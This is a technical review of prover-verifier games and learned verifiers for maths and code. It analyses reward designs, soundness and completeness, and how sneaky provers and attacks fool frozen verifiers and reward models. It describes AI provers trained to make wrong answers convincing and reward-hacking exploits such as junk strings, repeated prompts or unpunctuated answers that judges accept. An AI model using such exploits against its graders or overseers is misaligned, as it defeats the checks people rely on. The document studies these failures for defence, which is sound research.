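Like precision, though, this threshold depends on the share of correct solutions in the pool. If a well-calibrated verifier was trained on a balanced pool, a solution it scores at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct in that pool, but only a 50% chance in a pool where one solution in ten is correct.

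In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that training was much the same overall with either loss, and they chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience. The missing threshold is therefore a side effect of that choice, not a requirement of the game.

### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards, each combining the verifier's score with the answer's correctness in a different way. An answer suits the prover's role if it is correct when the prover is helpful or incorrect when the prover is sneaky.

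- **Signed relative convincingness** first subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores above average earns the difference if its answer suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution gets −1, whatever its answer.
- **Correctness-gated convincingness** gives the verifier's score if the answer suits the role. Otherwise it gives a fixed penalty, set at −2 to be lower than practically any score.
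- **The verifier's score alone** is the reward in what they call iterative goodharting. There are no roles. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions to one problem, with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. The average is zero, so subtracting it leaves the scores unchanged. The last column shows what the same solutions would earn without roles.

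| Verifier's score | Answer | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | wrong | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | right | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | right | −1 | −2 | −2 |

All three rewards favour convincing wrong solutions, the kind most likely to cause false acceptances. They differ in how they treat other solutions. Reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely if its reward is above the prover's usual reward, and less likely if it is below.

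With the signed relative reward, the average here is −0.25, and the unconvincing wrong solution is as far below it as the two right ones. Being wrong therefore doesn't increase the prover's reward unless the solution is also convincing. With the correctness-gated reward, the average is −0.75, and the unconvincing wrong solution is only slightly below it, at −1, while both right solutions are well below. Training therefore pushes this prover strongly toward wrong answers even before it has learned to make them convincing.

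The signed relative reward can favour an answer that doesn't suit the role. The sneaky prover gets −0.5 for a right solution that scores 0.5 above average, but −1 for an unconvincing wrong one. This breaks the assumption in Theorem 1 that a solution that suits the role always earns more. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this to prioritise convincingness, and found that doing so helped training converge. The correctness-gated reward fits the theorem better, but training with it worked less well, possibly because the two roles quickly settled into different styles.

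In the helpful role, the signed relative reward also works against false rejection. A right solution with a below-average score gets −1, no more than an unconvincing wrong one. Training therefore pushes the prover to replace right solutions that the verifier scores low with right solutions that it scores higher. This could lower the false rejection rate without any change in the verifier. It may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since a wrong solution that scores slightly above average gets a higher reward than a right one that scores below average.

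When the prover is rewarded only for the verifier's score, it writes correct solutions only until it finds incorrect ones that score higher. To train the next verifier, Kirchner and colleagues collected equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from checkpoints throughout the prover's training, so the data include both its early correct solutions and the later incorrect ones that exploited the verifier.

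Kim and Lee use a variant of the signed relative reward. An answer always receives a penalty of 2 if it doesn't suit the role or scores below average. They reverse the sign of above-average scores when the faithful translator has to defend a wrong answer, so that a more convincing defence receives a lower reward.

However, this does not remove the incentive to convince. Training generates four solutions at a time and rescales their scores to a variance of one, so no score can be more than about 1.7 above the average. Even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty than a below-average score, which is penalised by 2. The translator does best when its solution scores just above average, and if training pushes every solution in the group towards that, the average itself can rise.

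### Giving one error more weight

Kirchner and colleagues' formal version of the game gives the helpful and sneaky roles equal weight in the verifier's loss. Every useful pair in the comparison loss contains one right solution and one wrong one, so there is no simple way to weight false acceptances more heavily than false rejections. Making the verifier stricter requires raising the acceptance threshold after training.

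Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, make this choice during training. Their verifier, Arthur, has to classify an input, such as an image, but sees only a small part of it. Either a helpful prover called Merlin or an adversarial one called Morgana picks the part, and Arthur doesn't know which. Arthur can name a class or answer "Don't know!". When Merlin picks, only the correct class counts as a success. When Morgana picks, "Don't know!" also counts, because Arthur has not been fooled.

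Write P(correct) for the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and P(don't know) for the probability that it gives to "Don't know!". Arthur's loss is then

(1 − γ) × [−log P(correct)] + γ × [−log(P(correct) + P(don't know))],

where Arthur sees Merlin's choice in the first term and Morgana's in the second. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of soundness against completeness. Wäldchen and colleagues used values above 0.5 because they always wanted good soundness.

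A simple case shows why 0.5 matters. Suppose there are two classes, and a patch of blue sky appears equally often in both. Merlin and Morgana also send it equally often, so Arthur can learn nothing from it. If Arthur answers "Don't know!" with probability *d* and splits the rest evenly between the classes, then P(correct) = (1 − *d*)/2, and the loss is lowest at *d* = 2γ − 1.

| γ | Correct class | Wrong class | "Don't know!" |
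|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 80% |

With equal weights, Arthur does best by guessing every time, even though it can abstain. Each increase in γ from there lowers the chance that Morgana fools Arthur and, by the same amount, the chance that Arthur answers Merlin correctly. If Arthur always gives its most probable answer, it switches from guessing to "Don't know!" once γ passes 2/3.

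Wäldchen and colleagues used census data to test the effect of γ. They trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one fact about each person, and penalised Merlin for revealing the person's sex. With γ = 0, Merlin avoided the penalty by revealing education for men and working hours for women. Arthur could still use this code to tell men from women accurately, but Morgana could exploit it by swapping the two facts.

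Setting γ to 0.67 gave a soundness of at least 90%, but with the same penalty, Merlin went back to revealing sex. Raising the penalty until Merlin hid it again reduced Arthur's accuracy to 0.45, close to chance. The soundness requirement had made the code useless, leaving Merlin no good way to tell Arthur the class.

Average completeness can hide a loss concentrated in one class. On images of handwritten digits, when Merlin could show only a few pixels, Arthur tended to stop recognising one digit while still recognising the other. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore measure completeness on the class where Arthur does worst in their theorem linking both errors to how informative Merlin's choices are.

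*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more complex images by letting the provers choose from a list of recognisable concepts instead of from pixels. An abstention still counts as sound but not as complete.

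## Did verifiers become harder to fool over the rounds?

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, verifiers from later rounds were mostly harder to fool, meaning that a sneaky prover needed more training steps to do it. This held only for mid-sized verifiers, and the researchers did not report how the false acceptance rate changed. Anil and colleagues came closer to measuring that rate in 2021, though on much simpler tasks and without separate rounds.

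### Attacking a frozen verifier

A verifier can be accurate during training without checking anything. Anil and colleagues point out that it may have learned to spot a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that correlates with one of the answers. They therefore froze the verifier after training and attacked it in two ways. First, they trained the prover for another 500 steps, so that it could lose any tell. Second, they used an optimiser to adjust the numbers in the message directly, raising the verifier's confidence in "yes" as far as possible.

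They tried both attacks on two tasks. In the first, the prover sends one of 16 tokens, and the verifier has to tell from it whether a bit is 1. The prover can't send the token "1" when the bit is 0, so that token proves that the answer is "yes". The second task is to search for a blue plus sign. Each image is a 10 × 10 grid containing one plus, either blue or red, and the verifier sees only the parts it chooses to look at with the help of the prover's message.

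For comparison, Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers collaboratively, with a prover that was rewarded when the verifier was right. All the verifiers had a recall of 1.0, meaning they output "yes" whenever "yes" was correct, but they differed completely in how they handled cases where "yes" was incorrect.

| Task | Attack | Specificity after game training | Specificity after collaborative training |
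|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the bit | prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Guess the bit | message optimised directly | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Find the plus | prover trained further | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Find the plus | message optimised directly | 0.99 | 0.0 |

Anil and colleagues label these columns "precision" but use "specificity" in their captions, and only specificity fits the numbers. A verifier that correctly says "yes" to every "yes" case can't have a precision of 0. If half of the cases are "yes" cases, a verifier that always says "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0. The false acceptance rate was therefore 0% or 1% for the game-trained verifiers and 100% for the collaboratively trained ones, whose training didn't reward checking because they only dealt with an honest prover.

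Anil and colleagues report their best game-trained results. On the bit task, they kept training until the frozen verifier scored perfectly. On the plus task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, so they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. These results show that the game can produce a sound verifier, but not how often it does. Anil and colleagues also warn that the verifier might accept some incorrect proofs that are hard to find. Trying all 16 tokens could rule this out on the bit task, but a maths problem has too many possible wrong solutions to try them all.

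### Attacking the verifier from each round

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues train the prover against a fixed verifier, so each round is also an attack on that verifier. Within a round, the scores of both the helpful and the sneaky prover rose steadily. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. But the sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round to find highly convincing wrong solutions.

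Kim and Lee saw the same change between the first two rounds of their own version of the game. They also reproduced the original game with smaller, open models. In round 4, the sneaky prover had not caught up with the helpful one after eight passes through the training data, and Kim and Lee stopped there.

The extra steps may not mean that the verifier improved. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two sets of instructions, so training for one role could be slowing down the other. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that were only sneaky and set them against the verifiers from rounds 0 to 4. They used the three rewards from the previous section.

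| Attacker's reward | What the attack tests | When it counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | whether the extra steps came from the shared weights | 95% of answers are wrong, and the wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones from that round |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | whether the verifier also resists a different reward | same as above |
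| Verifier's score alone | whether the verifier resists plain pressure to convince | fewer than 20% of answers are right |

Each attacker trained for up to 8,000 steps. The provers that supplied the verifiers' training data in this experiment trained for 4,000 steps per round, so a verifier could face an attacker that had trained for twice as long as a prover did in one round.

The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded after round 0. When it had a thousandth, the attacks using signed relative convincingness and the verifier's score alone kept succeeding until round 4.

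The result for the larger verifier is more impressive. Its round 0 version had trained only on solutions from the untrained prover, so one round of sneaky solutions was enough to make it withstand all three attacks for 8,000 steps. Tuning is also less likely to explain this result, because Kirchner and colleagues had tuned their mixture of training data on verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

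Verifiers did not always become more robust under the other training rewards. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1, and the number rose again only from round 5. When the prover was trained on the verifier's score alone, later verifiers generally took longer to exploit with that reward. But attacks that used the other two rewards became harder against only some of these verifiers, so learning to resist one kind of attack did not reliably protect a verifier from another.

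### Picking the best of n solutions

Kirchner and colleagues also found that verifiers from later rounds were better at ranking solutions. For each test problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the helpful prover of the same round as the verifier and put together sets of *n* solutions, half of them right and half wrong. They then measured how often the solution with the highest score was right. Picking at random would give 50%. Without this balance, a more accurate prover would improve the result even if the verifier hadn't changed.

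This measure, balanced best-of-*n*, combines both kinds of error. The verifier picks a wrong solution whenever it scores that solution above every right one, either because it overrates the wrong solution or because it underrates the right ones. The result depends only on the top scores, so it may not reflect the error rates, as in these two invented sets of four solutions.

| Scores of right solutions | Scores of wrong solutions | Best of four | Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
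|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | 1 and 0 | right | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 and 2 | 3 and −5 | wrong | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The verifier picks correctly from the set in the top row, even though its accept-or-reject decisions there are no better than chance. It picks wrongly from the other set, where it makes fewer errors overall.

The improvement may not be a gain in soundness, for two more reasons. The wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which may be easier to spot than flaws planted by a sneaky prover. Each verifier also judged solutions from its own round, so the helpful prover's solutions may have become easier to judge. Testing all the verifiers on one fixed set of solutions would have helped show whether the verifiers had improved or the solutions had become easier to judge.

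The size of *n* matters because each additional wrong solution is another one the verifier might overrate. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) measured this effect by asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge Python programs without running them. On average, its picks achieved 84% of the best available quality when it had two programs to choose from, but only 73% when it had 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, showed no significant decline.

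### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Checkability training went much the same way for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Kirchner and colleagues report two failures outside that range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One solution to a problem about Shawna's father opens with several sentences about introducing "useful concepts", gives 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, and concludes that he paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this limited may be fundamentally unable to check solutions, in which case no amount of training against it would help.

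When the verifier had as much compute as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds. The provers were accurate, but their solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues think this happened because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, and so can more easily find solutions that exploit them.

Neither explanation has been tested, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could also be responsible. The small verifier's failure matters more because the game is meant to let people check models far more capable than the checker. If a ten-thousandfold gap is too wide, the method would stop working as provers grow unless verifiers grow too.

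### What the number of steps measures

Kirchner and colleagues interpret the increase in steps as an increase in the compute needed to train a prover to fool the verifier. This is reasonable, but the compute needed for an attack is different from a false acceptance rate.

When an attack with either of the role-based rewards succeeds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high on average as the helpful prover's right ones, whether the attack took 1,000 steps or 7,000. A verifier that took longer to fool may therefore end up accepting just as many wrong solutions. A verifier may also accept many wrong solutions when an attack fails. For example, if a prover trained on the verifier's score alone still gets 25% of its answers right after 8,000 steps, the attack has failed, even though the other 75% are wrong and may score well.

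The criterion for success can also shift between rounds, because it depends on the helpful prover's scores. If those scores rise, the sneaky prover needs a higher score to match them, so the attack takes more steps even if the verifier is no stricter with wrong solutions.

A study of other AI judges shows that a judge can have a high false acceptance rate and still go unexploited for many training steps. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small language model to solve maths problems, with another model judging its answers against a reference. One such judge accepted a lone curly bracket as the correct answer to 63% of problems. Yet the model never exploited this weakness in 300 steps of training against that judge, so the judge would look safe if measured by steps to exploit. The model wrote only five junk answers of any kind in 76,800 attempts, too few for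 training to reinforce.

Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to write different kinds of junk at chosen rates before training it against seven judges. The number of steps before an exploit took hold depended mainly on how often the model wrote that kind of junk multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. Across 14 exploits, the correlation with this product was −0.84, compared with −0.43 for the false acceptance rate alone. If an exploit takes hold after about *K* rewarded examples, then roughly

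steps to exploit = *K* / (*N* × *p* × *f*),

where *N* is the number of solutions per training step, *p* is the share of them that contain the flaw, and *f* is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier accepts. (The real number is lower, because *p* rises as training rewards the flaw.)

Suppose *K* is 500 and *N* is 256.

| Flawed solutions (*p*) | Share accepted (*f*) | Steps to exploit |
|---|---|---|
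| 2% | 50% | about 200 |
| 2% | 5% | about 2,000 |
| 0.2% | 50% | about 2,000 |

A tenfold increase in steps could mean that the verifier now accepts a tenth as many flawed solutions. It could equally mean that the verifier is as easy to fool as before, but only with a flaw that the prover seldom writes. Problem difficulty also matters. Using the same judges on easy and hard problems, Lyu and colleagues found exploits only on the hard ones, where an accepted junk answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

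Their exploits were crude strings that they had taught the model to write, and a subtle error in a maths solution may behave differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments that trained against deliberately flawed verifiers and scored the same work with an exact checker. Leniency led to exploits when it favoured something the model could learn to do.

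This suggests another reading of Kirchner and colleagues' results. Each round trains the verifier on flaws that earlier provers found, which are probably the easiest to find for a prover starting from the same weights. The remaining flaws may appear less often in the prover's solutions but be no less convincing. The verifier would then be better protected against an attacker with the same starting point and a limited budget, but someone who already knew one of the remaining flaws could use it without searching.

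### A stronger attack can change the answer

The number of steps also depends on how good the attack is. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models, which score chatbot answers much as a verifier scores solutions. One attack trained a model on the reward model's score for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. This resembles Kirchner and colleagues' attack, which used only the verifier's score. It succeeded on about 8% of prompts in a test that used a stronger reward model as a substitute for the truth. Another attack also rewarded answers that a second reward model scored low, which steered it towards answers that only the target overrated. It succeeded on every test prompt.

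The stronger attack also did much better against three leading reward models when people judged the answers, succeeding in 79% to 100% of cases, compared with 18% to 24% for the simple attack. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, and another to answers with no punctuation. A verifier that withstands a prover trained only on the verifier's score could still have weaknesses like these that the prover never found.

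Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack method no longer worked. Ordinary training against the new reward model could also continue for two to three times as many steps before the answers got worse. This is the closest parallel outside maths to Kirchner and colleagues' result, but it has a similar limitation, because the attack method that stopped working was the one that had produced the added training data.

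Other studies measure errors more directly. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and decided whether to accept. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). These are false acceptance rates for a prover that followed instructions and wasn't trained against this verifier. Zhang and colleagues note that they are not an upper bound for a more adaptive prover.

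*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks verifier errors during training. Its verifiers check answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models checks the verdicts. The "exploitation rate" is the share of newly accepted criteria that the panel rejects. Because it covers only accepted criteria, it is closer to a measure of precision than of soundness. A stronger verifier lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.

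Kirchner and colleagues could have measured soundness by setting each verifier's threshold to reject, say, 5% of the same set of correct solutions. They could then have given every attacker the same number of steps and reported what share of its wrong solutions passed. A falling share would have shown that the verifiers became more sound against that attack without becoming less complete on that set.

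### Retraining the verifier during an attack

Kirchner and colleagues retrain the verifier only between attacks. Reddy and Karmakar retrained theirs during the attack and compared it with a frozen copy. They first used search algorithms as attackers, on artificial programming tasks where running a program gives its true score. The frozen verifier overrated the attackers' programs by about 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining on the true scores of some of these programs reduced the gap to between 0 and 0.04, even for an attacker that detected each update and switched to programs unlike those already tested.

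They then trained a small language model for 400 steps to write Python programs. The verifier was a simple statistical model that scored the code without running it. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the verifier's score was the reward. In the fourth, the reward came from running the programs' tests.

| Source of the reward | Final reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.62 | 0.06 |
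| Verifier retrained on an AI judge's labels | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Verifier retrained on test results | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Test results themselves | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With the frozen verifier, the true score climbed to 0.62 and then collapsed, while the verifier's score kept rising. Retraining the verifier every 25 steps on the test results of a tenth of the new programs prevented most of the collapse. Labels from an AI judge helped less because the judge often mislabelled programs.

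The evidence for this is still thin. The table comes from a single run of each version, and Reddy and Karmakar deliberately chose a weak verifier so the exploits would be easy to see. They set their criteria for success in advance and reported several failures. For example, with real language models as judges, retraining did not lead to better selections, partly because most of the candidate programs were already good. They also never trained a model specifically to get around the retraining. The only attacker that accounted for the updates was a search program.

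The retrained verifier kept receiving correct labels for the attacker's latest outputs, an advantage most verifiers lack in use. People need a learned verifier mainly where such labels are scarce. Once the labels stop, the verifier is frozen, and an attacker can keep optimizing against it for as many steps as its compute allows.

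## Did verifiers go on accepting correct solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues do not report what share of correct solutions their verifiers rejected in each round. They report that the helpful prover solved more problems in later rounds, and that its correct solutions scored higher as each round of training progressed. Both results are encouraging, but they could occur even if the verifiers were rejecting more and more correct solutions. In a separate experiment on computer programs, Hammond and Adam-Day found that some verifiers came to reject too often.

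### A better prover is not a more accepting verifier

The helpful prover's accuracy rose across rounds but dipped at the end of each one. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the dip may occur because the helpful and sneaky provers share weights.

The grading program measures this accuracy without using the verifier, so the prover can improve while the verifier gets worse at recognising correct solutions. This invented example with 1,000 problems shows how.

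| | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions from the prover | 500 | 700 |
| Correct solutions that the verifier accepts | 450 | 560 |
| Prover's accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Verifier's recall | 90% | 80% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% |

More correct solutions get through in the late round, but the verifier rejects twice as large a share of them.

Something like this could happen because an improving prover starts to solve harder problems, where verifiers tend to reject more correct solutions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, whose verifier rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. Like the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game, it had no reference answer to compare with. The effect may be smaller for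 grade-school problems, which are all fairly easy.

The scores are better evidence than the accuracy because they come from the verifier. The verifier doesn't change within a round, so if the average score of correct solutions rises, the verifier probably accepts more of them at any fixed threshold. But in the first few rounds, the average score of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions rose to match that of the correct ones. If the two sets of scores also had the same spread, a threshold that rejected 95% of the wrong solutions would reject about 95% of the correct ones too. Raising the threshold to limit false acceptances could therefore undo all of the helpful prover's gains.

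Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, because each round has a new verifier that learns mainly to rank solutions. Later verifiers were better at picking a correct solution from a balanced set, but that measure doesn't separate rejecting correct solutions from accepting incorrect ones.

### The legibility tax

Although the helpful prover became more accurate, it still solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee put the accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively. The gap is an example of a legibility tax, the accuracy a prover loses when training also requires its solutions to be checkable.

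The prover trained only for correctness began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. After 8,000 steps the prover's accuracy dropped sharply because its solutions were hitting the maximum length.

The tax matters for completeness because the same loss can appear either as lower accuracy or as false rejections. Suppose a prover can solve 800 of 1,000 problems, but the verifier can check only 600 of the solutions. If the prover submits all 800, the verifier rejects 200 correct solutions, a false rejection rate of 25%. Now suppose training stops the prover from writing solutions the verifier can't check, and it gets those 200 problems wrong as a result. The false rejection rate falls to zero, and the prover's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. In both cases the user receives 600 correct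 solutions that the verifier has accepted.

These numbers are invented to match the size of the tax. Kirchner and colleagues do not report how their verifiers would have judged the solutions of the prover trained only for correctness. But the example shows that a low false rejection rate, had they reported one, could have meant either that the verifier had learned to recognise more correct solutions or that the prover had stopped producing the difficult ones.

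Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy the prover loses when it is trained to be legible. Their prover finds and explains the answer in the same text, so pressure to be clear may interfere with solving the problem. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the prover was less accurate but easier to follow, though they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

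They propose letting one model work out the answer by any method and training a second model to turn the working into a readable justification. They have a practical reason for this, but also a safety reason, which is that training directly on a model's working could teach the model to hide its intentions.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tried this approach with small open models. Their solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and their verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion. They used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school maths problems, giving half to the verifier and half to the solver and translator.

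They first trained the solver to answer correctly, then left it unchanged while they trained the translator, in its faithful and sneaky roles, for eight rounds. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

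The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the accuracies of 57.0% and 56.9% differ by about one problem, so the loss of accuracy had practically disappeared. However, the design almost guarantees this, because a translator that copies the answer preserves accuracy however bad its explanation is.

Completeness depends on whether the verifier accepted the translations of correct answers. Kim and Lee report average scores during training but no false rejection rate. Their other main result, that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round, is evidence about soundness.

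Despite the gap between 56.9% and 22.3%, the comparison with the ordinary game is not clear-cut. Kim and Lee's version of that game differs from the original in its models, reward, verifier loss and prompts, and they stopped it at the fourth round. The ordinary prover also has less room to think, because it has to reason and explain in a single text, while the new system's solver reasons at length before the translator starts. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax and suggest letting the ordinary prover reason first in future work.

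The researchers did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. In the samples they looked at, the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. They saw little improvement in a preliminary experiment with an even smaller verifier.

One of their samples suggests that short solutions may not always be easy to check. The problem asks for the total number of books borrowed from a library if people borrowed 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator's solution ends by adding 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds, its solution states that yesterday's number was 42, calculates today's as 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

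The two solutions are almost the same apart from the last line, so a checker has to supply the missing step to tell them apart. A strict verifier might reasonably reject the faithful solution as incomplete, which would count as a false rejection because its answer is right.

### Verifiers that learned to reject

Hammond and Adam-Day's verifier either accepts or rejects, so its errors don't depend on a threshold. They used 4,877 problems from APPS, a collection of coding challenges with tests for checking solutions. For each problem, they took a correct Python program written by a person and had GPT-4o-mini make a copy with a subtle bug. They kept the copy only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. The median change was seven characters.

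GPT-4o-mini also served as the verifier, and its instructions warned that the program had a 50% chance of containing a subtle bug. The provers were copies of GPT-4o. Hammond and Adam-Day compared a verifier working alone with several kinds of conversation:

- One prover sends a single message in favour of the program.
- The verifier questions one prover, which always argues for acceptance.
- The verifier questions two provers that have the same goal but cannot communicate with each other.
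- In a debate, one prover argues for acceptance and the other for rejection.

They trained the models for eight rounds. In each round, they started from the original models and fine-tuned them on all the rewarded conversations so far. For the verifier, these were the conversations that ended in a correct verdict.

Every kind of conversation improved accuracy modestly over training the verifier alone. Questioning one or two provers worked best, improving accuracy by around 11%, and also gave lower false rejection rates than the other methods, perhaps partly because these provers argue for acceptance and so make a reluctant verifier accept more often. But half of the programs were correct, so accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and accepting more programs could raise it only if the verifier gained more from accepting correct programs than it lost from accepting buggy ones.

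The lone verifier and the debate judge had higher precision than recall, which means the correct programs they rejected outnumbered the buggy ones they accepted. They are also the two verifiers whose low acceptance rates fell further when they trained on their own correct verdicts.

Hammond and Adam-Day adjusted the lone verifier's prompt extensively, but it still tended not to accept any program that might have a bug. Training also made its verdicts more uniform. When they sampled ten verdicts on each program, the verdicts tended to be all right or all wrong, so a majority vote would have corrected few of its mistakes.

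To remedy this, they split each round's conversations into two parts. They kept only the conversations with correct verdicts from the first part, as before, and kept all of the second part but replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true labels. The second part made up 80% of the conversations at first and shrank steadily to zero. Early training therefore included many acceptances, even if the verifier itself had accepted few solutions. The change needs no additional labels, since the original method already used the true labels to find the correct verdicts.

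This reduced the drift towards rejection and also made the lone verifier much more accurate. The average accuracy of verifiers that talked to provers changed only a little, rising in some cases and falling in others. But every kind of conversation left fewer programs on which the verifier was wrong all ten times, and debate left particularly few.

Hammond and Adam-Day think debate has its own bias, because the prover arguing for rejection only has to convince the verifier that one line has a bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

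One of their transcripts from before training shows how easily such an argument can succeed. The program had to output *N* different numbers, and the average of the medians of all runs of neighbouring numbers had to lie between *N* − 1 and *N* + 1. The prover arguing for rejection chose *N* = 4, supposed that the program would output 4, 5, 3 and 6, and listed the medians of all ten runs. It warned that the average could fall outside the range from 3 to 5, but the medians it had listed average 4.4, which is well within it. The verifier rejected the program. The program may have a bug, but this example is not evidence of one.

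The asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, though, because the lone verifier rejected too often even with no one arguing for rejection. Replacing some verdicts with true labels also helped the debate judge, even though one prover was still arguing against the program. A more capable verifier might even benefit from the asymmetry, because a claim that a particular line has a bug is easier to check than a claim that no line does.

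### Error rates outside the games

Researchers have measured both errors more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a model earns a reward if an automatic checker accepts its answer. Gupta and Joshi collect many of these error rates and attribute those for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The rates for reward models, which score solutions without a reference answer, come from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025).

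| Verifier | Task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B-RM | grade-school maths | 2.0% | 39.2% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | grade-school maths | 21.6% | 32.4% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
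| RM-Mistral-7B | Python programs | 53% | 23.3% | El Mansouri and colleagues |

Rule-based checkers compare the final answer with a reference answer. They rarely accept a wrong answer, but they may reject a right one in an unfamiliar form, such as 12/36 instead of 1/3. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found this tendency in three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, fell to 78% on a difficult dataset.

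Some figures quoted for this problem measure the share of rejected answers that were correct, rather than the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, for example, Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The false rejection rate can be much lower than such a figure. If a checker rejects 63 of 900 correct answers and all of 100 wrong ones, about 39% of its rejections are mistakes, but its false rejection rate is 7%.

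Gupta and Joshi conclude that language-model verifiers generally err towards accepting solutions, with AceMath-7B-RM as the exception. They think the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, and that its general type doesn't predict it well.

The figures for AceMath-7B-RM call for some caution. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong solutions by changing numbers in correct ones, which can leave equations that don't add up. Such errors are probably easier to spot than a flaw chosen by a sneaky prover. The model also produces a score, so its tendency to reject solutions depends partly on where they set the threshold.

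Without any correction for verifier errors, rewards from AceMath-7B-RM produced less accurate models than rewards from the Llama-based reward model, even though AceMath-7B-RM's two error rates add up to less (about 41%, compared with 54%). A small Llama model reached 52.5% accuracy with AceMath-7B-RM and 64.0% with the Llama-based reward model, and a small Qwen model reached 70.9% and 72.6%. Perhaps false rejections did more harm in this setting than false acceptances. Or AceMath-7B-RM may have made more errors on the solutions these models wrote during training than on the ones used to measure its error rates.

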